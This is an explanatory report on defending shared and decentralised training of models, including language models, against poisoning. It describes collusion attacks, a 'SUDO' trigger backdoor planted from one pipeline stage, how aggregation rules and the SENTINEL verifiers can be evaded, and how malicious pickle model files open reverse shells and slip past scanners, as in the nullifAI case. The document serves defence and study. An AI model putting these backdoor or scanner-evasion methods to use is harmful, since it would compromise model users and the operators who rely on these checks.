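Several attackers can work together, each multiplying their change only slightly. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let up to four participants in ten train on poisoned data and multiply their changes by 1.2. In the one-weight example, four attackers who each wanted a weight of 0.80 would move the average from 0.50 to 0.644 in one round, and they could repeat this in the next. The experiments ran for 20 rounds. With plain averaging, a Llama 2 model gave the attackers' negative answers to between 44% and 92% of prompts containing the trigger, depending on the backdoor method, and to at most 3% of prompts without it.

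When the attackers tried to plant a trigger that would make the same model comply with harmful requests, it complied with 43% to 57% of them when the trigger was present and 40% to 47% when it was absent. The attackers had weakened the model's refusals in general, which an ordinary safety test would probably reveal.

These results come from laboratory simulations, and four colluders among ten participants is a large share. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely when the participants are hospitals or banks, because they are bound by contracts and professionals maintain their software. That reasoning does not apply to projects that let strangers join.

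### Training across strangers' machines

Several groups now train language models from scratch over the internet, and people could join the two most recent runs below without the organisers' prior approval.

| Run | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Who could join | Scale of participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | Up to 14 machines (112 chips) at once |
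| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | Not stated |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | At least 70 participants in all |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone who passed admission checks | 330 contributors' machines |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs and compares it with the two earlier ones. The model scored about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, so training this way produces usable models, though not frontier ones. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that an earlier Bittensor project produced models of up to 14 billion weights.

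Every Covenant participant held the whole model and needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a cost that would keep out casual attackers but not a well-funded one. The participants combined their changes with a plain average, as in federated learning, so without safeguards an attacker in a round of 20 could have replaced the model by multiplying its change by about 20. The organisers therefore scored submissions by whether they reduced the loss, and rescaled each one relative to the median size. Rescaling stops an attacker from gaining influence through multiplication, but leaves each participant its ordinary influence. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, so one attacker would have had about 6% of the weight in the average, some 600 times the ceiling proposed for phones.

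Most people's computers cannot hold a large model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The company split the model's layers into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held one stage. A coordinating program sent each example to a machine in the first stage, which returned its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce. The program passed these to a machine in the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculated the loss. Gradients then passed through the same machines in reverse order. Several machines held copies of each stage and periodically averaged their weights.

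In this arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, a dishonest participant can corrupt two things. It can alter the weights of its own stage, which reach other participants through averaging, much as in federated learning. It can also alter the activations and gradients it passes on, which the next machine uses without averaging them first.

False activations can make an honest machine damage its own weights. Suppose the next machine has one weight, 3, which it multiplies by the activation it receives. The correct activation is 2, the target output is 7, and the loss is half the squared error. The output is 6, so the gradient for the weight is (6 − 7) × 2 = −2, and the machine correctly raises the weight slightly. If the attacker sends 4 instead of 2, the output is 12 and the gradient is (12 − 7) × 4 = 20, so the machine lowers the weight instead, by a step ten times as large.

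*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, sets out a threat model for this kind of training. It assumes that attackers control fewer than half the machines in any stage and that honest operators run the first and last stages, which handle the training text and the loss. An attacker may send constants, random noise, stale values, or real values with flipped signs or altered sizes. Errors can grow from stage to stage, so a monitor may first detect them at an honest machine in a later stage and flag the wrong participant.

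These attacks aim to disrupt training, and a rising loss can reveal them, but a backdoor is harder to notice. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted one while controlling only the second of four stages in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Their attacker saw neither the training text nor the model's answers. Before the joint fine-tuning began, it took a public copy of the base model and trained only its own stage, so that the model would comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO". During the joint training, it gradually added the resulting change to its stage.

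The finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests containing the trigger, while a model fine-tuned without the attack complied with 20%. The loss on the main task, answering questions about finance, hardly changed. After further safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. But safety training erased the change when the attacker added it all at once.

The attacker in the experiment had one large advantage, because nobody else held a copy of the attacker's stage, so no averaging diluted the change. In Pluralis-8B, other machines held copies of every stage. Pluralis also kept the first and last stages for itself, let only its own machines calculate the averages, and checked that each newcomer was running unmodified software. But after admission, a contributor's machine ran on hardware that Pluralis did not control, and the company could observe it only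 through what the machines reported or published.

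## How can malicious updates be excluded from a shared model?

A server that receives each participant's update separately can replace averaging with an aggregation rule that limits how much a few dishonest participants can change the result. In the one-weight example, the shared weight is 0.50, nine participants submit it unchanged, and an attacker who wants 0.80 submits 3.50. The plain average of the ten values is 0.80, as the attacker intended.

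### Clipping large updates

Multiplying an update works only if the server accepts updates of any size. A server can instead clip them, which means shrinking any update Δ that is longer than a limit B:

$$\Delta_{clipped} = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta\|/B)}$$

‖Δ‖ is the update's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If B is 0.10, the attacker's change of 3.00 shrinks to 0.10 and the new weight is 0.51. The method doesn't require knowing the number of attackers, but it does rely on most honest updates being shorter than B and on attacks needing longer ones.

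*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption about attacks on a digit reader and a CIFAR-10 picture classifier, with one attacker among the 30 or 40 participants in a round. The attacker planted a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. Limits of 4 for the digit reader and 5 for the classifier prevented this, even when the attacker used methods designed for clipped systems. Without clipping, an attacker who took part in every round could maintain a backdoor, but a suitable limit stopped that too, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

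Those backdoors changed the answers to common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars. Clipping was much less effective when the attacker chose rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style or photographs of Southwest Airlines planes. Honest participants have few such examples, so their updates rarely correct what the attacker teaches the model, and the attacker can succeed with small updates. A trigger phrase that nobody else types would presumably give an attacker the same advantage.

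*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) clips the combined model instead of each update and adds random noise after each round. To classify an input, the server makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote. The researchers proved that this method prevents a backdoor from changing a given answer, but only if the backdoor alters the training data by less than a calculated amount.

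### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle submitted value for each weight separately:

$$w_j = \text{median}(w_{1j},\, w_{2j},\, \dots,\, w_{nj})$$

In the example this gives 0.50, and it would still give 0.50 if the attacker submitted a million. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each weight, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} w_{(i)j}$$

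Here w₍ᵢ₎ⱼ is the i-th smallest value submitted for weight j. With k = 1, the result is again 0.50. The median works only if most participants are honest, and the trimmed mean works only if k is at least the number of attackers. Both also require the honest values to be close together, because an attacker can always shift the result within the range of the honest values.

### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum compares whole updates instead of single weights. The server first assumes a number of attackers, f. It then gives each update a score, the average squared distance to its n − f nearest updates, counting itself:

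$$s(x_i) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest } n-f}\|x_i - x_j\|^2$$

With ten participants and f = 1, each honest update is identical to the eight other honest ones, so its score is 0. The attacker's update has as its nearest nine itself and eight honest updates at a distance of 3, so its score is 8 × 9 / 9 = 8. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score and discards the rest, including eight honest ones. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, where m is at most n − f.

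Both rules need attackers to be a minority (n − 2f > 0). As Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show, no rule can guarantee a result near the honest average once half the participants are attackers. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may send anything at all.)

### Comparison with trusted data

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the server a small dataset of its own. In each round the server trains on this data to produce a trusted update, Δ₀. It weights each participant's update by how closely its direction matches the trusted one, and gives no weight to an update that points the opposite way:

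$$t_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

The fraction in the first formula is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and −1 for updates in opposite directions. Suppose a model has two weights and the trusted update is (0.03, 0.04), whose length is 0.05. If an attacker submits (−3, −4), the similarity is −1 and the server gives the update no weight. If the attacker submits (0, 5), the similarity is 0.8, so the server gives the update a weight of 0.8 but shrinks its length from 5 to 0.05.

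FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because the server compares each update with its own instead of with other participants' updates. But the trusted data must resemble the participants' data. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) made the trusted data less balanced in a test on shopping records, and accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when they raised a bias setting from 0.1 to 0.7. They also object that holding client data on the server defeats the purpose of federated learning. An operator could avoid that by writing or buying the examples, although such data may be less representative.

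### Attacks within normal variation

Real participants never agree exactly, so attackers can avoid detection by submitting values within the honest range. Suppose seven honest participants submit 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, and three attackers all submit 0.56. The attackers' values aren't unusual, because an honest participant submitted the same one. The table compares the results with those from the single large update, assuming the server knows the number of attackers in each case. The honest average is 0.50 in both cases.

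| Rule | One attacker at 3.50 | Three attackers at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.518 |
| Clipping at 0.10, then averaging | 0.51 | 0.518 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Krum | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| MultiKrum (m = n − f) | 0.50 | 0.543 |

The rules that resisted the large update best now do worse than the plain average. MultiKrum discards the honest values 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48 because they are furthest from the cluster the attackers have joined. If the attackers repeated this every round and honest training did not pull the weight back, a median moving by 0.03 a round would reach 0.80 in ten rounds.

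Bareilles and colleagues worked out how far such an attack can go. They define a rule's robustness coefficient, κ*, as the worst possible ratio between its squared error and the honest participants' own variance:

$$\kappa^{*} = \sup\ \frac{\|r - \bar{x}_S\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here r is the rule's result, S is the set of n − f honest participants, x̄_S is the average of their updates, and σ² is the variance of those updates, which is their average squared distance from x̄_S. The supremum (the largest value the ratio can approach) covers every possible set of submissions and every choice of who is honest. In the example, MultiKrum's error is 0.043 and the honest standard deviation is 0.04, so the ratio for that one attack is about 1.15.

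Practitioners already preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it did better in experiments, but this was the first proof that MultiKrum's error has any limit. For 100 participants and 10 attackers, the paper's formulas put the coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90, and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. The ranges overlap, so they do not prove that MultiKrum's worst case is better in this case. The new upper limit for Krum is only about 3% below the previous one.

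The guarantee is weaker when honest participants' updates vary more. If they vary twice as much, attackers can move the result twice as far. The guarantee also limits only how far the result can be from the average of the honest updates, and a small shift may be enough for a backdoor.

### From Fang's attack to XFED

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes targeted attacks, such as backdoors, which damage one task and leave the others alone, from untargeted attacks, which lower overall performance or stop the model from converging. Much of the research on aggregation rules concerns untargeted attacks, including influential work by Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020), who tailored malicious updates to the server's aggregation rule. They designed versions of their attack for Krum and the trimmed mean, and assumed that the attackers could coordinate.

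Mouri and colleagues built XFED, an attack in which the attackers never communicate. In the scenario they imagine, malware infects many phones and works independently on each. It computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction. It sets the size of the shift based on how much the shared model has been changing between rounds, which every participant can see. The attack doesn't require knowing the aggregation rule or anyone else's updates.

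Each pair below gives a model's accuracy without and with the stronger of the two versions of the XFED attack, when 20% of participants were malicious. The models read digits (MNIST) or classify pictures (CIFAR-10).

| Aggregation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% → 13.6% | 86.5% → 10.0% |
| Median | 94.6% → 82.4% | 82.4% → 56.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% → 79.5% | 80.4% → 29.2% |
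| MultiKrum | 94.6% → 82.1% | 81.6% → 59.6% |
| FLAME, which clusters similar updates | 93.3% → 14.1% | 84.3% → 16.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.5% → 88.1% | 80.2% → 71.4% |

Coordination among attackers mattered less than earlier researchers had assumed. In Mouri and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Fang's attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 52.4 points and XFED lowered it by 51.2, although Fang's attackers knew the aggregation rule and shared their updates. Fang's attack did more damage than XFED under the median (34.6 points against 26.1) but less under MultiKrum (12.6 against 21.9).

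The 20% share is harder to accept because it is 2,000 times the 0.01% ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for consumer services. On MNIST, a 5% share defeated five of the tested defences, but that is still 500 times the ceiling. The CIFAR-10 test simulated 50 participants who all took part in every round. This resembles a group of companies or hospitals, and Mouri and colleagues themselves consider it extremely difficult to break into several such networks. They also tested 50,000 simulated participants, of whom 500 joined each round, and XFED still beat the other attacks against almost every defence except FLTrust. Malware could plausibly infect many phones, but the tests don't show that it would reach a fifth of a service's users.

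XFED also visibly reduces the model's accuracy, so an operator who sees it drop to 56% can stop training and return to an earlier version. A backdoor doesn't cause such a visible drop. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust when an operator can collect suitable data, and MultiKrum otherwise, provided attackers make up less than 20% of participants.

### Honest participants who look malicious

Suppose nine hospitals submit 0.50 for a model weight and a tenth, which treats an uncommon disease, honestly submits 0.70. The median is 0.50, so the tenth hospital's value has no effect on that weight. Krum would discard its entire update. Both methods exclude the participant with the most unusual patients as if it were an attacker, and they will do so in every round.

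Xie and colleagues point out that many aggregation rules assume all participants' data comes from the same distribution, which is seldom true in federated learning. The more the data differs between participants, the more legitimate updates a strict rule rejects, but loosening the rule makes it easier for attackers to get malicious updates accepted.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can exploit fixed assumptions about how many attackers there are. They may behave honestly for several rounds to gain trust, then all attack at once. Some defences split each round's updates into two clusters and discard the smaller one. This excludes honest participants in rounds without an attack and keeps the attackers in rounds where they are the majority.

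One method relies on a few participants whom the server already trusts. It reduces each update to a point whose two coordinates capture the largest differences between updates. It then groups nearby points and uses the trusted participants to identify the honest group. A small generator network adds artificial points around that group's edge. If these connect the group to an isolated honest update, the server readmits that update.

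Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, keep unusual updates but change their direction. The server calculates a trusted direction from a small vetted dataset and turns updates towards it, correcting them more the further they point away. This preserves some of what an unusual participant learned. Both methods still depend on the server having participants or data it can trust, and on these being typical of the honest participants.

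### When the server cannot see the updates

All the rules that compare updates conflict with secure aggregation, which protects privacy by hiding each update from the server. In a common version, pairs of participants agree on a random number, which one adds to its weight and the other subtracts. If their weights are 0.50 and 3.50 and the number is 8.20, they send 8.70 and −4.70. The server can calculate the sum, 4.00, but can't detect that either original weight was unusual, so it can't take a median, calculate Krum scores or clip individual updates.

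In principle, cryptography can calculate a median on hidden values, but Lycklama and colleagues judged the cost prohibitive. Their system, RoFL, asks each participant to prove that its update is within a size limit. The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Participants first commit to their values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an overview, gives the basic form of the commitment to one entry of an update:

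$$C = g^{\Delta}\,h^{r}$$

Here g and h are public numbers in a group where nobody can feasibly work backwards from a power to its exponent, and r is a random number that hides Δ. A participant cannot later claim to have committed to a different value. If two participants commit to a and b with random numbers r and s, multiplying the commitments gives

$$g^{a}h^{r}\times g^{b}h^{s} = g^{a+b}\,h^{r+s}$$

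which is a commitment to the sum. The server can therefore check that the commitments match the total it received, while the proofs show that each hidden value was within bounds. An attacker who wants to send 3.00 where the limit is 0.10 cannot produce a valid proof.

The proofs are short because their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. But the computation needed to make and check them grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is a lot for a phone when the model is large. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) compares the main designs. A round trip here is one exchange of messages between the server and the participants, and each one means waiting for slow or disconnected phones.

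| System | Round trips per total | If a participant breaks the protocol | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 6 | The server must abandon the total | Proofs for every weight |
| EIFFeL | 4 | The server can continue | Each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants |
| ACORN-robust | 9 to 13 for 1,000 participants | The server can continue | Waiting for many round trips |
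| Armadillo | 3 | The server can continue | About 1.6 times as much computing per participant as ACORN-robust |

Abandoning the total protects the model from that update, but it also lets a single attacker halt training by cheating in every round. Armadillo prevents this. In some tests, it calculated a total up to 8.9 times as fast as ACORN-robust. Its tests assumed that at most 5% of participants were malicious and at most 5% dropped out. Its privacy guarantee depends on the server following the protocol.

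Even a perfect proof ensures only that an update stays within the limit. Malicious participants can still misreport their inputs within the permitted range, as Ma and colleagues note. RoFL therefore stops model replacement, but not the small, repeated updates that planted backdoors on rare inputs in its designers' experiments.

Armadillo's participants sign their public messages, so the server can verify who sent each message and that nobody altered it on the way. Signing doesn't exclude poisoned updates, though, because an attacker who has joined the project or taken over an honest participant's phone can sign one with a valid key. If something else revealed the poisoning, the signature would help the operator find and remove the sender.

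*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses group signatures to stop members from gaining weight by submitting repeatedly. A group signature proves that the signer belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. The proposed version also lets the server recognise two submissions from the same member in one round. An attacker with 179 approved accounts could still make 179 submissions.

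### Checking machines in a training pipeline

In pipeline parallelism, aggregation rules can't check the activations and gradients that pass from stage to stage. Having two machines do every calculation and comparing the results catches any discrepancy but halves the training speed. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi and colleagues instead placed trusted programs, called verifiers, between the stages. The verifiers run on cheap, ordinary processors and don't repeat the calculations.

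Each verifier keeps a running average m of the activations that a stage's machines produce, and another of the gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here h̄ₜ is the average across the stage's machines at step t, and β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. If the running average is 2.00 and the machines now average 2.10, the new value is 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 2.01. The verifier measures how far each machine's output is from the previous running average in four ways, including the average difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags a machine if any of the four measures is far outside the recent range.

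Honest machines occasionally produce odd values, so the system bans a machine only after five violations, or at once if its deviation is 100 times the threshold. A run of 100 clean steps cancels a violation. When a verifier flags a machine, it warns the verifiers at later stages not to blame the honest machines that received the flagged machine's output. The system also needs a warm-up of about 1,000 steps with only honest machines to learn what normal values look like.

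In the main tests, 128 machines, arranged in 16 stages of eight, trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights. Two machines in each stage (25%) were malicious, but only a quarter of these attackers were active at once. The F1 score combines the share of attackers caught with the share of bans that were correct, and is 100% only if both are 100%. A lower final loss is better.

| What the attackers sent | F1 score | Final loss without checks | Final loss with SENTINEL |
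|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations of zero | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations with added noise | 88% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with noise near the edge of the normal range | 88% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Gradients with every sign flipped | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
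| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have wrecked the model. It also caught attackers who knew how it worked and kept running averages of their own. When 37.5% of the machines carried out a mixture of attacks, it scored between 87% and 90% on three datasets. The score fell to 80% for a model with 4 billion weights trained on 176 machines. In that test, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack. Detection also became less reliable when more than 60% of the attackers acted together.

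Four kinds of false gradient, all involving flipped signs, escaped detection completely, so the results don't support the introduction's claim of F1 scores consistently above 90%. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to notice are also too small to do much damage. They prove a version of this for cases where attackers are a minority at every stage and the detection threshold is fixed at τ. Training then still ends up near a point where the gradient is zero, at a distance proportional to τ.

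For attacks meant to disrupt training, the results mostly support this. The worst undetected attack in the table raised the loss by 0.17, while the worst detected one raised it by nearly 8. But 0.17 is not negligible. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so the damaged model gave correct tokens about 16% less probability on average. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold, while the real system adjusts its thresholds during training.

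An honest majority at every stage is also hard to guarantee. The paper gives a formula for how many attackers a project can tolerate if it assigns machines to stages at random. With 16 stages of 100 machines, the formula guarantees an honest majority at every stage with 95% probability for up to 528 attackers out of 1,600. With 16 stages of eight machines, as in the main tests, it can't give that guarantee even for a single attacker, because it is too conservative for such small groups. The experiments avoided the problem by fixing the number of attackers in each stage.

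The argument about limited damage does not carry over to backdoors, because it concerns how well the model learns its training text, and a backdoored model can learn that text well. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single stage hardly changed the loss on the main task. Many different models have almost the same loss, so proving that training ends near one of them does not rule out a backdoor.

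The verifiers would also have little to detect, because they check only the activations that the training text produces. If that text never contains the trigger, the behaviour it sets off never appears in those checks. An attacker that changes its weights slowly might also shift the running average along with them. Ersoy's attacker controlled its whole stage, which SENTINEL's assumptions rule out. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested only attempts to disrupt training and list backdoors among the remaining threats, so it is still an open question whether a minority of machines could plant a backdoor without crossing the thresholds.

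## How can a model file run code on the computer that opens it?

A tampered model file can give an attacker control of the computer that opens it, even if the weights are untouched. Whether this is possible depends largely on the file's format.

### How pickle rebuilds a model

In memory, a model is a collection of Python objects, such as tables of weights and layer settings. Serialization turns these objects into a sequence of bytes that can be saved in a file, and deserialization turns the bytes back into objects. Some formats store only values, but pickle, the format built into Python, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order.

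The interpreter keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile whose top item it can add or remove. In simplified form, a file might rebuild a 2 × 2 table of weights like this:

1. Find the library function that builds tables, and put it on the stack.
2. Put the table's shape and its four numbers on the stack.
3. Call the function with those values, and put the finished table on the stack.
4. Stop, and return the item on top.

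The file identifies the function in step 1 by name, and Python will fetch almost any function installed on the computer. Pickle is designed this way so that programmers who create a new type of object can choose the function that rebuilds it. An attacker can instead choose a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run with the user's access to files and the network, and the rest of the file can still produce a working model.

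*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about this danger back to 2011. PyTorch, now the main framework for developing models, nevertheless made pickle its official format in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). Attackers often use pickle to open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets them type commands on it. The security company Rapid7 has described pickle models that delivered a remote-control program for Windows, Linux and macOS.

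### Code outside the weights

A model can come with harmful code even if its weights are harmless. A standard loading library supports only the layer designs its developers have added, so a team with a new design often publishes Python files that define it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. An attacker can copy a popular model, alter its Python files and present the copy as an improved version.

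*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2,107,935 model repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, a smaller hub. The repositories with such code include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers then checked the code that could run during loading. Bandit, a general-purpose code checker, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, though more than three quarters of its warnings concerned a common, low-risk Python statement. Another checker, Semgrep, flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe ways of loading data. A flagged repository does not necessarily contain an attack. Four scanners that Hugging Face uses to check uploads reported nothing in this code, but they mainly examine serialized model files, so a clean result is weak evidence that the Python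 files next to the model are safe.

Attackers can also use configuration files to run code. These files normally hold settings such as the number of layers, but a setting can specify which code the loading software uses. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites work by Ding and colleagues on detecting configurations that trigger code during loading without any change to the model file.

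Code can also hide in a model's computation graph, the set of operations that turns its input into an output. The Keras framework has a Lambda layer, which lets a developer insert a Python function between ordinary layers, and some Keras files store that function's compiled code. TensorFlow has operators that read and write files. These operators may act only when the model runs, so a check of the loading step can miss them. (An architectural backdoor also sits in the graph, but it changes the model's answers and leaves the computer alone.)

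Researchers don't fully agree on which formats are safe. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classes ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as safe from code injection. Kellas and colleagues say an attacker could abuse its operations in specific settings, although they know of no real attacks. They also report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, so most defences concentrate on it.

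### Scanning for dangerous functions

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would fetch. It then compares these functions with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of safe ones, or both. A denylist misses any dangerous function left off the list, while an allowlist flags harmless models that need an unlisted function.

Zhao and colleagues ran an early large scan with a system called MalHug. For more than three months, it monitored a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracted suspicious code from model files and from the scripts that load some datasets. It then traced how data moved through that code to find combinations such as reading system information and sending it to a server.

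By mid-2024 it had covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. One dataset script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Some of the other finds were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm.

That is about one malicious model in 7,800, but the true rate could be higher. Zhao and colleagues had no large collection of correctly labelled models to test MalHug on, so they could not calculate how many attacks it missed or how often it raised false alarms. Their results also suggest that function names are poor evidence of an attack. The scan found 3,775 uses of getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, and none was malicious.

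Liu and colleagues tested four scanners by building malicious files designed to get past them. They first looked for routes by which popular libraries open pickle data, for example inside a compressed archive. They found 22 and put an easily recognised malicious call at the end of each, so that a miss would mean the scanner hadn't looked there. All four scanners completely missed 19 of the routes.

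The researchers also found nine ways to make scanners fail partway through a file, seven of which defeated every scanner. They collected 133 functions, most of which can do damage even though their names may look harmless. Protect AI's online scanner, the best of the four, missed 89% of these, and the others missed nearly all. These percentages come from files built to exploit gaps, so they don't estimate the share of ordinary attacks that scanners miss.

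The scanners were 2025 versions, and some suppliers have since fixed weaknesses. Protect AI updated its scanner, and the Keras team blocked one loading route. Nvidia fixed one route in its NeMo toolkit but postponed fixing another, saying it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable".

### The nullifAI case

Attackers had already used one such gap on Hugging Face. The security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced on 6 February 2025 that it had found two malicious models there, and named the technique nullifAI. Each model contained a reverse shell that connected to a fixed internet address. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not marked either model as unsafe.

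ReversingLabs gave two reasons why Picklescan missed the malicious code. The uploaders had packed the files with a different compression method from PyTorch's usual one, which probably kept Picklescan from examining them and also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. The pickle data was also broken, but only after the malicious instructions. Python carries out each instruction as it reaches it, so the reverse shell would start before the error appeared. Picklescan tried to validate the whole file first and stopped at the error. To confirm this, ReversingLabs damaged a harmless test file in a similar way. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, and the file's code still ran.

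ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, although CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks, dates the discovery to February 2025. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. It is therefore wrong to describe nullifAI as new in 2026. Calling it a "campaign" is also a stretch, because ReversingLabs found two models that did not imitate popular ones and thought they looked more like a test of a new method.

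### Judging what a function is for

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scanner that checks how a file uses each function. The scanner uses the machine-learning framework's own loader to find the pickle data, so it searches the same places the framework would. It then follows the instructions, but replaces each suspicious fetch or call with a placeholder that records what would have happened. It removes the routine steps from this record and gives the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else. For instance, if getattr retrieves part of an image detector, the file is probably harmless.

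Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO's figures are averages over three runs.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
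| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The two error rates count only files that a scanner could scan, so they make the older tools look more accurate than they are. ModelScan missed seven of the roughly 83 malicious files it scanned and could not scan the other nine, so it failed to identify about 17% of all 92. PickleScan's score of 0% leaves out at least seven malicious files that it could not read.

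The harmless files were also unusually difficult. Of the 959, 706 had either no valid scan result on Hugging Face or an "unsafe" label there, so PickleScan may raise fewer false alarms on typical models. Its warnings are still common, though. Among 8,859 popular pickle files with a scan result on Hugging Face, 34% were labeled "caution" or "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Liu and colleagues warn that users who see many false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

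Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. MalHug's scan found 76 malicious pickle models among roughly 362,600 pickle files. If the rates in the table held for those files, DITTO would catch all 76 but also flag about 2,500 harmless files, and PickleScan would flag about 104,000 harmless files.

DITTO's perfect detection score should also be read with caution, because a scanner that misses 3% of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. The result depends on the language model too. When Qin and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the small GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, which they describe as obvious demonstrations of attacks. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. This failed in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that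 a more sophisticated attempt might work.

### Restricting what a file can call

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, weights_only, that follows pickle's instructions but doesn't import anything outside a short allowlist. This blocks even dangerous functions that no scanner knows about, unless they are on the list. PyTorch introduced the mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

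In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even in the restricted mode, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The record, dated 18 April 2025, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The finder's report, reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch*, says that PyTorch's documentation had described this mode as safe, so careful users relied on it. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

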